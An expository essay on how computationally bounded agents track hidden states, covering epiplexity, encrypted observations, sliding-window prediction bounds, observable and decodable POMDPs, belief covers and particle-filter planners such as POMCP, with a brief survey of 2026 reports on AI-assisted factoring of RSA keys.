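| Memory | Shannon information about the bit | Usable before the key arrives | Usable with the key |
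|---|---|---|---|
| The bit itself | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The ciphertext | 1 bit | about 0 | 1 bit |
| 20 bits computed quickly from the ciphertext | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

The ciphertext and the key are each useless alone, but together they provide one bit of usable information. An agent that valued its memory only by what it can use *now* would therefore have no reason to keep the ciphertext. An agent that expects to receive a key has to value its memory by how it could use it later.

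Usable information also requires a choice of what to predict. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define a measure for the data as a whole. Their observer wants to describe data X as briefly as possible, and can only run programs that finish within a time limit T. The description has two parts, a program P that assigns a probability to every possible data string, and a code for the actual data based on those probabilities. The best program minimises the expected total length

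|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the length of the program in bits. *Epiplexity* is the length of the best program, and it measures the structure that the observer can extract. The second term, for the same program, is the *time-bounded entropy*, which measures what still looks random to the observer.

Time-bounded entropy can be far larger than Shannon entropy, as pseudorandom generators show. A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short random seed into a long sequence that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from coin tosses. If the seed has 256 bits and the output has a million, the output's Shannon entropy is at most 256 bits, because the seed determines the whole sequence. Finzi and colleagues prove that for a polynomial-time observer, the time-bounded entropy is almost exactly a million bits, while the epiplexity stays close to a small constant.

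One can treat the generator as a hidden Markov model whose hidden state is the seed and the current position. After about 280 symbols, an ideal filter would almost certainly have eliminated every seed but one, and it would predict all later symbols without error. A polynomial-time agent can't predict the next symbol better than chance. If nobody will ever reveal the seed, the agent's log of past symbols is useless for prediction, and it should store nothing. When a key might arrive, the limit on computation made an agent keep 2,048 bits instead of one, but here, with no key coming, the same limit makes it keep none instead of 256.

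A bounded agent's probabilities may also violate Bayes' rule. If a function rearranges all strings of n bits and its input is random, Shannon's measure gives n bits of uncertainty for the input and output together, whichever is predicted first. Finzi and colleagues prove that if the function is fast to compute but intractable to invert, the total for a polynomial-time observer is larger when the output is predicted first, by an amount that grows faster than log n. They deduce that a polynomial-time model that correctly predicts outputs from inputs can't be consistent with Bayes' rule when it infers inputs from outputs. A filter has to infer states from the observations they caused, so an agent could have a perfect model of how its world produces observations and still be unable to compute what they imply about the world's state.

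### The assumptions at the end of 2026

The encryption example requires factoring N to be hard, because anyone who can factor N has the key. Even if factoring is hard, the residuosity assumption might be false, because nobody has proved the two problems equivalent. Large quantum computers would break both assumptions, since they could run Shor's algorithm, which factors in polynomial time.

Factoring on ordinary computers has also advanced. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Stephen Weis used Anthropic's model Claude to adapt existing software and factored an 896-bit number in ten days, using about 30 years of graphics-processor time. This didn't require a new algorithm (Newsroom America, *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears*, 2026). In November, AI agents at Google DeepMind found cheaper attacks on 1,024-bit keys for RSA, a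 widely used scheme that also relies on the difficulty of factoring. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that keys of 2,048 bits and more remain secure. An agent with enough processors can therefore work out the belief that an 896-bit ciphertext determines, but nobody has published a practical way to do this at 2,048 bits.

Later that month, rumours spread that an AI company had found a polynomial-time factoring algorithm. The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) found no public confirmation. Some of the talk concerned papers from Google Research. According to BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026), these papers proved the running time of the standard factoring method without unproven assumptions but did not make the method faster.

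The US National Security Agency then warned in December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption systems in use. The discoveries are unpublished. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects conflicting readings of the warning. Matthew Prince of Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, advised treating everything based on RSA or elliptic curves as affected. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred that the discoveries mainly affected elliptic curves, which don't rely on factoring, and that RSA might serve as a stopgap. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that nobody has "cracked" encryption. As of early December 2026, no published result refutes the factoring or residuosity assumption, but both deserve less confidence than they did a year earlier.

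The argument about the three agents would still hold if this particular scheme were broken, because it needs only some scheme in which anyone can encrypt and only the key holder can decrypt. One alternative is encryption based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, describes a quantum algorithm from Anthropic that solves the problems behind some lattice schemes, those using lattices with extra algebraic structure. It runs in slightly more than polynomial time, though it is too slow to be practical. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic said that three companion papers had raised its confidence in lattices without that structure.

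### Worlds without a codemaker

One objection is that encryption is a contrived example. Ciphers are designed to make inference infeasible, unlike the weather, a factory or a patient's body. Results about ciphers might therefore have little relevance to the memory of ordinary agents.

Some real agents, like the polynomial-time agent, store data they can't read because it may become readable. The NSA, as quoted by Tsai, warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt when they become able to. Oil companies similarly keep old seismic recordings and reprocess them when better algorithms appear.

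Under the residuosity assumption, the encrypted bit is a counterexample to the claim that limits on time and memory always lead an agent to a summary no larger than the exact belief. The example is artificial, but one counterexample is enough to refute a universal claim. A claim about what usually happens would need evidence of how common such cases are, which this example does not provide.

Some evidence comes from systems without a secret key. Finzi and colleagues trained language models on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, each cell's new value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. The models were given a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. They learned the automaton called rule 15 almost immediately. On rule 54 they improved steadily and extracted a lot of structure, and on rule 30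 they made no progress.

Rule 30 looked like pure noise to these models, but a few lines of code can predict it exactly, using about 3,000 cell updates per row. The experiment therefore shows that the models had difficulty finding a procedure, not that running one takes too much computation. In a second experiment, Finzi and colleagues used only eight steps of rule 30. A model learned to predict the last row from the first as well as possible, but remained worse than an ideal observer at inferring the first row from the last.

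Eight steps of Rule 30 are too few to make a one-way function. Each final cell depends on 17 starting cells, so the tree algorithm for networks of low treewidth could infer the first row in time proportional to the row's length, although its tables would have billions of entries. The measured gap is therefore a limit of the trained model. Reversing Rule 30 may be intractable when the number of steps grows with the row's length, as many researchers believe.

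In chess games, similarly, a final position followed by the moves that led to it was harder for models to predict than the moves followed by the position, and models also learned more structure from the harder order. So reasoning from effects back to causes can take more computation even in data that nobody designed to be secret, and hidden parities make a stream hard to predict without any encryption. But in most of these cases, partial effort still gives a partial answer. Boyen and Koller's traffic monitor came very close to the exact belief in a fraction of the time, whereas an agent that does half the work of breaking a good cipher learns almost nothing about the bit.

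The encrypted bit is also unusual because it never goes out of date, so the agent has to keep the ciphertext as long as the key might still arrive. In a process like the alarm machine, where the hidden state keeps changing at random, old observations soon stop mattering, and an agent can delete them even if it never worked out what they meant.

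## Keeping a short window of recent observations instead of a belief

An agent that can forget old observations without losing much might store only the most recent ones, unprocessed. Maintaining this window takes no inference, because the agent just adds each new symbol and deletes the oldest. For the alarm machine, a very short window is enough. The best forecast of the next symbol from the latest one alone has an average KL divergence of 0.007 bits from the forecast based on the whole history. With the latest two symbols, the divergence falls to 0.0007 bits.

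Short windows also predict well, on average, in processes where the distant past never loses its influence.

### Why bad forecasts don't last

Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction with a Short Memory*, prove a bound that covers any random process. It depends on the mutual information I between past and future, which is the number of bits by which knowing the whole past reduces the average uncertainty about everything that follows. For the best forecast from the latest ℓ symbols,

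average KL error ≤ I / ℓ

To keep the average error below ε, a window of I/ε symbols is therefore enough.

Two forecasters both know the model, but the veteran has seen the whole history and the newcomer starts watching now. If their forecasts for the next symbol agree, the newcomer loses nothing by having missed the past. If they differ, the veteran's forecast is the right one, so it will tend to give a higher probability to the symbol that appears, and the newcomer learns something about the past from that symbol. The newcomer's expected loss at each step, measured by KL divergence, equals the information that the new symbol gives about the missed past.

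By the chain rule of information theory, these amounts add up to the information that all the new symbols together give about the missed past, which can't exceed I. The newcomer therefore loses at most I over the first ℓ steps, or an average of at most I/ℓ per step. An agent with a sliding window of ℓ symbols always has ℓ recent symbols, more than the newcomer had at any of those steps, so its average loss is no larger.

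In a hidden Markov model, the past can affect the future only through the current state, so with n states, I is at most log₂ n bits. For a model with 1,024 states, I is at most 10 bits, and a window of 10/0.1 = 100 symbols keeps the average error below 0.1 bits. An error of that size still allows the probability of an event to be wrong by up to 0.19 on average. To reduce this error in probability to 0.01, the bound requires a window of about 35,000 symbols.

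The bound does not require mixing, whereas Boyen and Koller's limit on accumulated error relied on random change in the hidden state. Sharan and colleagues give the example of a process that repeats a fixed string of n bits forever. Its starting position in the string determines every later symbol, so the effect of that position never fades. But if the string has 1,024 random bits, a given stretch of 20 symbols has less than one chance in a thousand of appearing elsewhere in it. An agent that remembers the latest 20 symbols can therefore almost always tell where the process is in the string and predict the next symbol. If a hidden fact keeps affecting the symbols, the agent can learn it again from them, and if it affects only a few symbols, forgetting it can spoil only a few forecasts.

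Some processes need windows as long as the bound suggests. Suppose a process cycles through 1,024 states in a fixed order. Each state has a label, 0 or 1, drawn at random in advance, and emits a symbol that matches its label with probability 0.6. An agent that knows its position forecasts the next symbol with a probability of 0.6 or 0.4. An agent that doesn't can do little better than 0.5, which raises its average loss by 0.029 bits per symbol. Each symbol also gives at most 0.029 bits of information about the position, so collecting the 10 bits needed to identify the position takes at least 344 symbols. The formula log₂ n / ε gives the same length for ε = 0.029. Sharan and colleagues use cycles like this one to prove that, for some hidden Markov models, windows shorter than a fixed fraction of log n / ε are not enough, even with unlimited computation.

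I measures how long the window has to be for predictions to be good on average, but an exact predictor can need much more memory. Sharan and colleagues point to cases in which any summary that preserves everything relevant to the future is exponentially longer than I.

### Filtering on demand

An agent that knows the model can get the best possible forecast from its window by running the filter over it, starting from the long-run frequencies of the states. In the model with 1,024 states, one update takes about a million multiplications, so a forecast from a window of 100 symbols takes about a hundred million. An agent that keeps a belief does about a million multiplications for every symbol, even when it needs no forecast. The window takes less computation if the agent needs a forecast less than once every 100 symbols. It also takes only 100 bits of memory if the alphabet has two symbols,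 while the belief is a list of 1,023 numbers.

Keeping a window moves the computation from updating a belief to computing a prediction from the window, which can be infeasible. The pseudorandom generator from the discussion of encrypted observations has a 256-bit seed and a million possible positions, so log₂ n is about 276. A window of 2,760 symbols would bring the average error down to 0.1 bits for an agent with unlimited computation, but a polynomial-time agent with the same window still couldn't predict the next symbol better than a coin toss.

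The agent could also look up each forecast in a table with one entry for every possible window. For a window of 100 binary symbols, the table would have about 10³⁰ entries.

### Learning the forecasts from data

An agent without a model can fill in such a table by finding earlier occurrences of its current window and counting how often each symbol came next. Sharan and colleagues prove that this method works for hidden Markov models, even with a single long sequence. But the sequence must be long enough for typical windows to recur, so its length must grow like d^ℓ, where d is the number of symbols in the alphabet.

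This is far more data than the model's size suggests. A hidden Markov model with 1,024 states and two symbols has only about a million parameters, and an agent with unlimited computation could learn to predict it from a number of symbols of roughly that order. Sharan and colleagues show that efficient algorithms probably can't come close to this in general. If certain constraint problems are as hard as researchers believe, any algorithm whose running time is polynomial in d needs about

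d^(log n / ε)

symbols, up to a constant factor in the exponent, for some families of models. Counting windows is then close to the best that an efficient learner can do on those families.

In the processes Sharan and colleagues construct, each symbol stands for a variable with a secret value, 0 or 1. The process emits k random symbols, then m bits, each giving the parity of a group of those symbols' values (whether the number of ones is odd or even). Occasionally it replaces these m bits with random bits. An agent that knows the secret values can predict the m bits well by keeping m running parities and its place in the cycle. An agent that has to work out the values from examples faces a hard constraint problem, because an incomplete set of values barely helps predict a parity. For alphabets of two symbols, they rely instead on the difficulty of learning a parity from noisy examples. The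 fastest method they cite takes time 2^(k / log k) for k bits, only slightly better than exhaustive search.

In these processes the belief is small and trivial to update, and the only difficulty is finding the update rule. Parities are also unusually fragile, since one corrupted symbol reverses the answer. Sharan and colleagues suggest that processes that remain predictable when some observations are corrupted may need much less data.

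For small models, an agent that reasons about hidden states can learn far faster than one that counts windows. Han, Jiang and Wu (2024), in *Prediction from compression for models with infinite memory*, consider an agent that has seen N symbols from a model with fixed numbers of states and symbols. Earlier results, based on windows, guaranteed an error of order 1/log N. Han and colleagues prove that the best achievable error is of order (log N)/N, and that an algorithm which averages over possible sequences of hidden states achieves it in polynomial time. For a million symbols, ignoring constant factors, the two rates are 0.07 and 0.000014. But the algorithm's running time grows very quickly with the number of states. For larger models, Han and colleagues use windows whose length is of order log N, and they prove under cryptographic assumptions that efficient algorithms can't do much better.

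### One question in ten thousand symbols

An agent can have a low average error and still fail completely on the one forecast that matters. Suppose a process runs in cycles of 10,000 symbols. The first symbol is a random bit, the next 9,998 are coin flips, and the last repeats the first. Only the last symbol is predictable, but an agent with a window of 100 symbols has to guess it, so it loses one bit. It loses nothing on the others, where no agent can do better than guess, so its average error is 0.0001 bits per symbol.

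An agent that keeps a belief gets this symbol right with 15 bits of memory, one for the first symbol and 14 to count the steps. An agent that keeps a window has to store almost 10,000 symbols to do the same.

Sharan and colleagues draw the same lesson about language. The main point of a story is rarely in any one short passage, but a predictor that sees only short passages can still have a low average error. They therefore describe their theorem as partly a negative result about using average error to measure progress, and suggest scoring predictors at selected steps instead, much as a comprehension test does. They think average error often does matter in financial forecasting, where the theorem supports using simple methods.

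Success in a control problem often depends on a single observation that a short window has already dropped. Suppose a robot passes a sign that shows whether the exit is to the left or the right of a junction 1,000 steps ahead. The corridor looks the same in both cases, so a robot that keeps only its last 100 observations can predict what it will see at almost every step. But when it reaches the junction, the sign is no longer in its window, and it turns the wrong way half the time.

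### Sensors that make the filter forget

A short window is enough for control if the observations keep revealing the hidden state. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, use a condition called observability, which earlier researchers had introduced. Take any two beliefs b and c about the current state, and let P_b and P_c be the distributions of the observation that they imply. The sensor is γ-observable if

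‖P_b − P_c‖ ≥ γ · ‖b − c‖

for every such pair, where the double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences. Beliefs that differ a lot must therefore lead to noticeably different forecasts of what the agent will see. The alarm machine has γ = 0.8. A sensor that shows the true state half the time and otherwise a random one has γ = 1/2. In the corridor γ is 0, because "exit on the left" and "exit on the right" look the same. It is also 0 in the formula game, where the values that the agent sees reveal nothing about the secret clause.

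Observability can fail even when every two *states* give different distributions of observations. Suppose the state is a pair of bits, and the sensor reports one of them, chosen at random, and identifies which. Any two states differ in at least one bit, so their reports have different distributions. But an even mixture of 00 and 11 gives the same distribution of reports as an even mixture of 01 and 10, so γ is 0. Observability also requires at least as many possible observations as states.

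The condition places no restriction on how the state changes. This matters in control because the agent's actions affect those changes, and it would be hard to guarantee that every policy produces enough random change for Boyen and Koller's contraction theorem to apply. A designer can often improve the sensors but usually can't change the dynamics of a patient or a machine.

Observability makes the filter forget its starting point because the observations correct the error. Suppose the true belief is b, and an agent that has lost the earlier history uses c. After the next observation, the expected KL divergence between the two updated beliefs is

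D(b ‖ c) − D(P_b ‖ P_c)

The divergence therefore falls on average by the difference between the two forecasts, and observability ensures that this difference is substantial whenever the beliefs are far apart. The transition to the next state can't increase the divergence.

This argument alone proves only slow forgetting, with a window that grows like 1/ε. Golowich and colleagues show that when the average divergence falls slowly, the divergence varies so much from one observation to the next that its square root still falls quickly on average. The expected distance between the two beliefs then shrinks exponentially, so the window needs to grow only like a power of log(1/ε).

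In easy cases, forgetting is very fast. Suppose there are 1,024 positions, and the sensor shows the true one half the time. Each report multiplies the odds of the reported position, relative to any other, by 1,025. If a stationary agent starts with a uniform belief and receives the same report twice, that position has a probability of 0.999. In a window of 20 reports, about ten are correct, so the agent's earlier belief has almost no effect. The theorem's guarantee is much weaker because it has to cover every possible change of state. For 1,024 states, γ = 1/2 and a distance of 0.1, the better of the two proofs requires about three million observations.

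Golowich and colleagues use this result to plan. For every window of the latest L actions and observations, their algorithm starts from a uniform belief, runs the filter over the window and treats the result as the agent's belief. Then it works backwards from the last step and chooses the best action for each window. The approximate beliefs can be badly wrong for a few unlucky histories, but they are close to the exact ones on average under every policy, which is enough to make the plan nearly optimal.

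The running time is quasipolynomial, meaning that for a problem of size K it grows roughly like K raised to a power of log K. If K is 1,000, K³ is a billion, K^(log₂ K) is about 10³⁰, and 2^K is about 10³⁰¹. Quasipolynomial time is much shorter than exponential time, but it can still be far too long for any computer.

Golowich and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound, but their proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Aaronson says OpenAI and Anthropic refuted in 2026. Without that hypothesis, the proof leaves open whether a faster planner exists. Its construction resembles the formula game, except that the agent sets about √n of the n variables at once, so a round takes only about √n steps. The sensor reveals the whole state half the time, but in roughly one round in 2^√n it reveals nothing useful. The game has enough rounds for this to happen many times, and in those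 rounds the agent can be sure of satisfying the secret clause only if its values satisfy the whole formula. The tables all have size about 2^√n, up to constant factors in the exponent. The construction therefore still shows that a polynomial-time planner for observable problems would solve formulas in about that time, but it rules out such a planner only if solving formulas takes longer.

### Keeping track of the last correct guess

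In the corridor, the right decision depends on a sign that the robot saw 1,000 steps earlier, so no short window is enough. Dobson and colleagues found a different summary that works there and requires only that the sensor be decodable. A sensor is ρ-decodable if some rule, possibly a randomized one, guesses the current state from the current observation alone and is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. If the robot can see how far along the corridor it is, it can guess the rest of the state, "left" or "right", by tossing a coin, so ρ = 1/2.

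Decodability is a weaker condition than observability. Dobson and colleagues prove that every γ-observable sensor is at least γ²/9-decodable, while the corridor has γ = 0 and is still decodable. Decodability is also easier to check, because a linear program finds the largest possible ρ in polynomial time, whereas finding the largest γ is NP-hard.

If the agent knew that a particular guess had been right, it could ignore everything earlier and run the filter forward from the guessed state. It never knows this, but if L is large enough, at least one of its latest L guesses is almost certainly right. The agent therefore stores its latest L observations, guesses and actions, and gives each guess a weight equal to the probability that it is the most recent correct one.

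Suppose signs are correct nine times in ten, and the sign pointed left. The robot's belief is then 0.9 for "left" and 0.1 for "right". Suppose also that its last three guesses, from oldest to newest, were "left", "right" and "right". If the exit is on the right, the most recent correct guess is the newest one, so the newest guess has a weight of 0.1. If the exit is on the left, the most recent correct guess is the oldest one, so the oldest guess has a weight of 0.9. The middle guess has a weight of 0, because whenever it is correct, the newest guess is too.

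Now the robot tosses the coin again and guesses "left":

| Guess, from oldest to newest | Weight before the new guess | Weight after it |
|---|---|---|
| left | 0.9 | 0 |
| right | 0 | 0 |
| right | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| left | – | 0.9 |

The guesses for "left" still have a total weight of 0.9. Even if the robot continues for 1,000 steps and deletes the sign and every old guess, the weights will still contain the information from the sign. They would lose it only if all the stored guesses were wrong, which has a probability of about one in a million for 20 guesses made by coin toss.

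In general, each stored guess leads to its own belief about the current state, which the agent can compute by running the filter forward from that guess. The full belief is the average of these beliefs, weighted by the probabilities that the agent stores. When a new observation arrives, the agent raises the weights of the guesses that predicted it well and lowers the others. Dobson and colleagues prove that this update needs only the stored observations, actions, guesses and weights. (In their proof, the agent tracks a rarer event than a correct guess. This event has probability ρ/2 in every state, and whenever it occurs, the guess is correct.)

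The method therefore doesn't require the filter to forget anything. Dobson and colleagues give an example in which a filter forgets very slowly. There are two groups of n states, and the state moves at random within one group without ever leaving it. Half of the observations show a pair of states, one from each group, and one of the pair is the true state. The other observations give weak evidence about the group. With n = 10,000, each of these takes one of two values, with probabilities 50.25% and 49.75% for one group and the reverse for the other. An agent that had lost track of the group would need about 300,000 observations to identify it with an error rate of 2.5%. But an agent that guesses one of the two states shown is right at least a quarter of the time overall, so the weights on a short list of guesses are enough to preserve what it knows about the group.

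In the corridor, the weights are an indirect way of storing the number 0.9. They save memory when there are many states, because there is only one weight per stored guess. Suppose an agent acts for 100 steps, can earn up to 1 at each step, and is willing to lose at most 1 in total. With ρ = 1/2, Dobson and colleagues' formula gives L = 43. If there are two actions, a million states and a million observations, the stored data and rounded weights take about 2,600 bits, while the exact belief is a list of a million probabilities.

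Finding a good policy still takes quasipolynomial time. The planner computes an action for every possible value of the memory, and 2,600 bits have about 10⁷⁸⁰ possible values, so no computer could fill in the table of actions even though the memory itself is small. If all the sizes in the problem are at most K and the sensor's quality is fixed, the methods of Dobson and colleagues and of Golowich and colleagues both use on the order of (log K)² bits while the agent is acting. Dobson and colleagues leave open whether fewer bits would be enough.

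### When only a few beliefs can occur

Planning can also be manageable because the agent reaches only a limited variety of beliefs. Hsu, Lee and Rong (2007), in *What Makes Some POMDP Problems Easy to Approximate?*, measure this variety by the covering number, the smallest number of points needed for every reachable belief to lie within a distance δ of one of them. The alarm machine's seven stored forecasts from 0.2 to 0.8 form such a cover, since every reachable forecast is within 0.05 of one of them.

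Hsu and colleagues prove that, for discounted rewards, one can find a nearly optimal action in time polynomial in the covering number. Their algorithm searches forward through possible futures. When it reaches a belief close to one it has already evaluated at the same depth, it reuses the earlier value instead of searching further.

Hsu and colleagues use Tag as their main example. In Tag, a robot chases a moving target around a grid of 29 cells. The robot always sees its own position, but sees the target only when they are in the same cell. The model has 870 states, and researchers at first considered it a serious challenge, but within two years a program found an approximate solution in under a minute. Hsu and colleagues later reduced this to less than five seconds. The problem is easier than it looks because the robot knows where it is, so its uncertainty covers only about 29 positions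 of the target at a time. They found that the reachable beliefs still span at least 860 dimensions, so the problem is not easy because those beliefs lie in a low-dimensional part of the space of all beliefs.

The theorem can't fully explain the five seconds, because with δ = 0.1, Hsu and colleagues' upper bound on the covering number of Tag is still above 10⁷⁰. The real number may be much smaller, and the measure has some experimental support. *Covering Number as a Complexity Measure for POMDP Planning and Learning* reports that on several small benchmark problems, the covering number predicted difficulty far better than the number of states did. Newer planning work still uses it, for example *Partially Observable Reference Policy Programming* (2025).

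A good policy might visit only a few of the many reachable beliefs. Hsu and colleagues prove that approximating the best achievable reward is NP-hard even if the beliefs that occur under an optimal policy have a small cover. Given a suitable cover, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, so the difficulty is in finding out which beliefs matter.

Small covers and short windows help with different problems. Golowich and colleagues describe an observable problem in which no cover of the reachable beliefs is much smaller than exponential in size. Their planner still works because it only has to approximate well the beliefs that occur often.

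### Beliefs in another form

Some of these agents hold beliefs in a fairly plain sense. An agent that uses Hsu and colleagues' method computes its belief at each step and then treats it like a similar one. Dobson and colleagues' agent stores probabilities of when a guess was last correct, rather than probabilities of states, and updates them by Bayes' rule. Because 43 short runs of the filter turn these probabilities into a belief, the belief is readable from the agent's memory, apart from a small error due to rounding and the unlikely case in which every stored guess was wrong.

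The window planner is harder to classify. The designer computes a belief for every window, but the finished controller contains only a table that lists an action for each window, with no probabilities. The window in its memory approximately determines the belief, and anyone with the model could recover that belief by running the filter over the window. The controller doesn't contain the model, so it can't.

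*Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) holds that all successful planning methods sort the reachable beliefs into clusters, "perhaps implicitly", and that each memory state represents one cluster. The controller's windows fit this description only loosely. A stationary agent that has received the reports 5, 812, 5 has almost the same belief as one that has received 5, 97, 5, but their windows are different. An agent that needed to save memory would merge the two windows, as Nayebi's minimality condition requires. A window is easy to maintain because the agent doesn't work out which of its contents matter.

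The best candidate for an agent without beliefs is the one that learns by counting which symbols follow each window. It doesn't model hidden states, and Sharan and colleagues' theorem guarantees that its forecasts will be good on average if it has enough data. I see no reason to insist that an agent judged only on its average forecasts have beliefs about hidden states. But the counting agent needs an enormous amount of data, and it fails in the corridor, where success depends on a single bit from long ago.

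None of these methods makes a single update easier, so in the factory with 100 machines even a window of one observation can be too much to process exactly.

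## Tracking with a few samples: planning programs and people

An agent that can't compute the exact belief about a factory can still guess its state. A guess that marks each of the 100 machines as working or faulty takes 100 bits, and the agent can simulate the next step from it with 100 table look-ups and random draws. A particle filter stores a set of such guesses, called particles, and revises them as observations arrive. A thousand particles take 100,000 bits, while the exact belief takes about 10³⁰ numbers.

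### A belief made of guesses

In each update, the agent first moves every particle forward by drawing a random next state from the model. It then weights each particle by the probability of the actual observation in that state. Finally, it resamples by drawing a new set of particles from the old one in proportion to their weights, so that good guesses multiply and bad ones tend to disappear.

The table follows ten particles for the alarm machine through two alarms and a silence. The random draws are made up but typical.

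| Stage | High-alarm particles | Low-alarm particles | Estimated probability of high-alarm | Exact probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Weight by the first alarm | total weight 4.5 | total weight 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Resample | 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Move forward | 7 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Weight by the second alarm | total weight 6.3 | total weight 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
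| Resample | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Move forward | 8 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Weight by the silence | total weight 0.8 | total weight 1.8 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

After the second resampling, no particle is left in the low-alarm regime. Particles can move back to it at the next step, because each has a one-in-five chance of switching. If the regime could never change, the agent would remain certain of the high-alarm regime whatever it heard afterwards.

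To estimate the probability of an event, the agent adds up the weights of the particles in which the event is true and divides by the total weight. With N independent samples from the belief, the typical error is √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the true probability, regardless of the number of states. For p = 0.5, that is 0.05 with 100 samples and 0.025 with 400. Particles also keep the correlations that a product of separate groups discards. For the two machines on one power line, both would have failed in about 41 of 100 samples, which is the right proportion.

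The same set is a very poor record of the whole belief. A thousand particles give zero probability to almost all of the factory's 10³⁰ states, so the KL divergence from the exact belief is usually infinite. An event with a probability of one in a million will probably be true in none of the particles, and the agent will treat it as impossible. A small set of particles therefore represents the posterior only for questions whose answers don't depend on rare events.

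### Search trees that carry their own beliefs

*Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (Silver and Veness, 2010) presented a planner called POMCP that uses the same simulations to choose actions and to update the belief. It needs only a simulator, not tables of probabilities. The simulator takes a state and an action and returns a next state, an observation and a reward.

POMCP builds a tree of possible future histories. Each simulation starts from a randomly chosen particle and follows the tree until it reaches a history that is not yet there. It adds that history, finishes with random or roughly sensible actions, and uses the total reward to update the averages along its path. Inside the tree, the program picks the action with the highest value of

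V + c · √(log N / n)

where V is the action's average total reward so far, n is how often the simulations have tried it after this history, N is how often they have reached this history, and c is a constant. Suppose c = 10, and one action has averaged 10 over 90 trials while another has averaged 9 over ten. Their scores are 12.3 and 15.8, so the next simulation tries the second action, about which the program knows less.

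Once the agent has acted and received a real observation, POMCP moves to the matching branch and deletes the rest of the tree. The states that simulations visited on that branch become the new particles. They have no weights, because a simulated state is kept only if its simulated observation matches the real one exactly.

The main benchmark is Rocksample, in which a robot explores a grid of rocks, finds out which are valuable, samples those and leaves. The table compares POMCP with random simulations that build no tree, and with the best planner that reasons about all states at once. POMCP and the random simulations had one second per action and some hints about sensible actions.

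| Grid and rocks | States | Simulations without a tree | POMCP | Best full planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7, 8 rocks | 12,544 | 9.5 | 20.7 | 21.5 |
| 11 × 11, 11 rocks | 247,808 | 8.7 | 20.0 | 21.6 |
| 15 × 15, 15 rocks | 7,372,800 | 7.6 | 15.3 | – |

On the middle problem, the full planner prepared for about 1,000 seconds, and POMCP matched it with four seconds per action. But the state counts make the belief look harder to represent than it is. The robot knows its own position and each reading concerns a single rock, so 15 probabilities describe the exact belief in the largest version. The full planners received a factored description of this kind, and POMCP did not.

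Silver and Veness's other two problems are much larger. In Battleship, the program fires at ships hidden on a 10 × 10 grid, with about 10¹⁸ possible states. POMCP sank all the ships in over 50 fewer shots than random play, and in over 25 fewer than a player who shoots at random but avoids cells next to a known hit where no ship can be. Most of this advantage came from the sampled belief, since simulations from the same kind of particles did almost as well without a search tree.

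The third problem is a version of the video game Pac-Man with about 10⁵⁶ states, in which the player gets only ten bits per step, such as whether a ghost is in sight to the north. Without hints, POMCP averaged 260 points and the treeless simulations 130. With hints, POMCP exceeded 300 and the simulations reached 230. These scores show that a sampled belief was useful, but we can't tell how much its errors lowered the reward, because no exact planner can run on a problem this large to provide a comparison.

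### What the number of particles has to cover

Silver and Veness proved that POMCP's values converge to the optimal ones if the belief at the root of the tree is exact. Lim, Becker and colleagues (2022), in *Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs*, study weighted particles instead. They treat the whole list of particles and weights as if it were a fully visible state, so that any planner for fully observed problems can work with it. They prove that values in this substitute problem are probably close to the true ones if the list is long enough. One condition on the number of particles C is

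C ≥ (4 · V · d / λ)²

Here V is the largest possible total reward, and λ sets the permitted error. A run of observations has one probability given a particular sequence of states and another overall, and d is the largest ratio of the first to the second. This ratio is a form of Rényi divergence, a family of measures related to KL divergence. A second condition makes C grow with the number of steps the planner looks ahead.

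The number of states does not appear in the formula, but d can grow with it. Suppose each of ten machines is faulty with probability 1/2, independently, and has its own sensor that is right nine times in ten. A correct reading has probability 0.9 given the machine's true state and 0.5 overall, a ratio of 1.8, so for ten correct readings d is 1.8¹⁰, or about 357. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, and the permitted error in value is 1, the formula requires about 80 billion particles for ten machines and more than 10⁵⁶ for 100.

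These numbers are sufficient but may not be necessary, though the difficulty behind them is real. Suppose we compare 1,000 random guesses about the 100 machines with 100 sensor readings. A typical guess agrees with about 50 readings, and the best with about 66. Each further agreement multiplies a guess's weight by nine, so the best guess outweighs one that agrees with 64 readings by 81 to 1. Nearly all the weight falls on a few particles, often just one, and resampling fills the memory with copies of guesses that contradict about a third of the sensors. Yet the exact belief is simple here, because the machines are independent and each has a 0.9 probability of being in the state its sensor reports.

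Filters without weights fail in a different way, when no particle's simulated observation matches the real one. Continuous observations guarantee this problem, because a simulator never produces exactly the same number twice. Each simulated observation then opens a new branch with a single particle, so the belief there contains no uncertainty.

Lim and colleagues show the consequences in a problem called Light Dark. An agent on a line has to stop at position 0, but its sensor is accurate only near the light at position 10. It does well to go to the light first, work out where it is, and then walk back. With one second of planning per step, a planner with weighted particles scored 58.9 on average, while POMCP scored −14.9. A rule that chose the best action on the assumption that the state was about to become visible scored 3.3, because under that assumption visiting the light has no benefit.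 A short hand-written strategy did as well as any of the planners, scoring 62.0.

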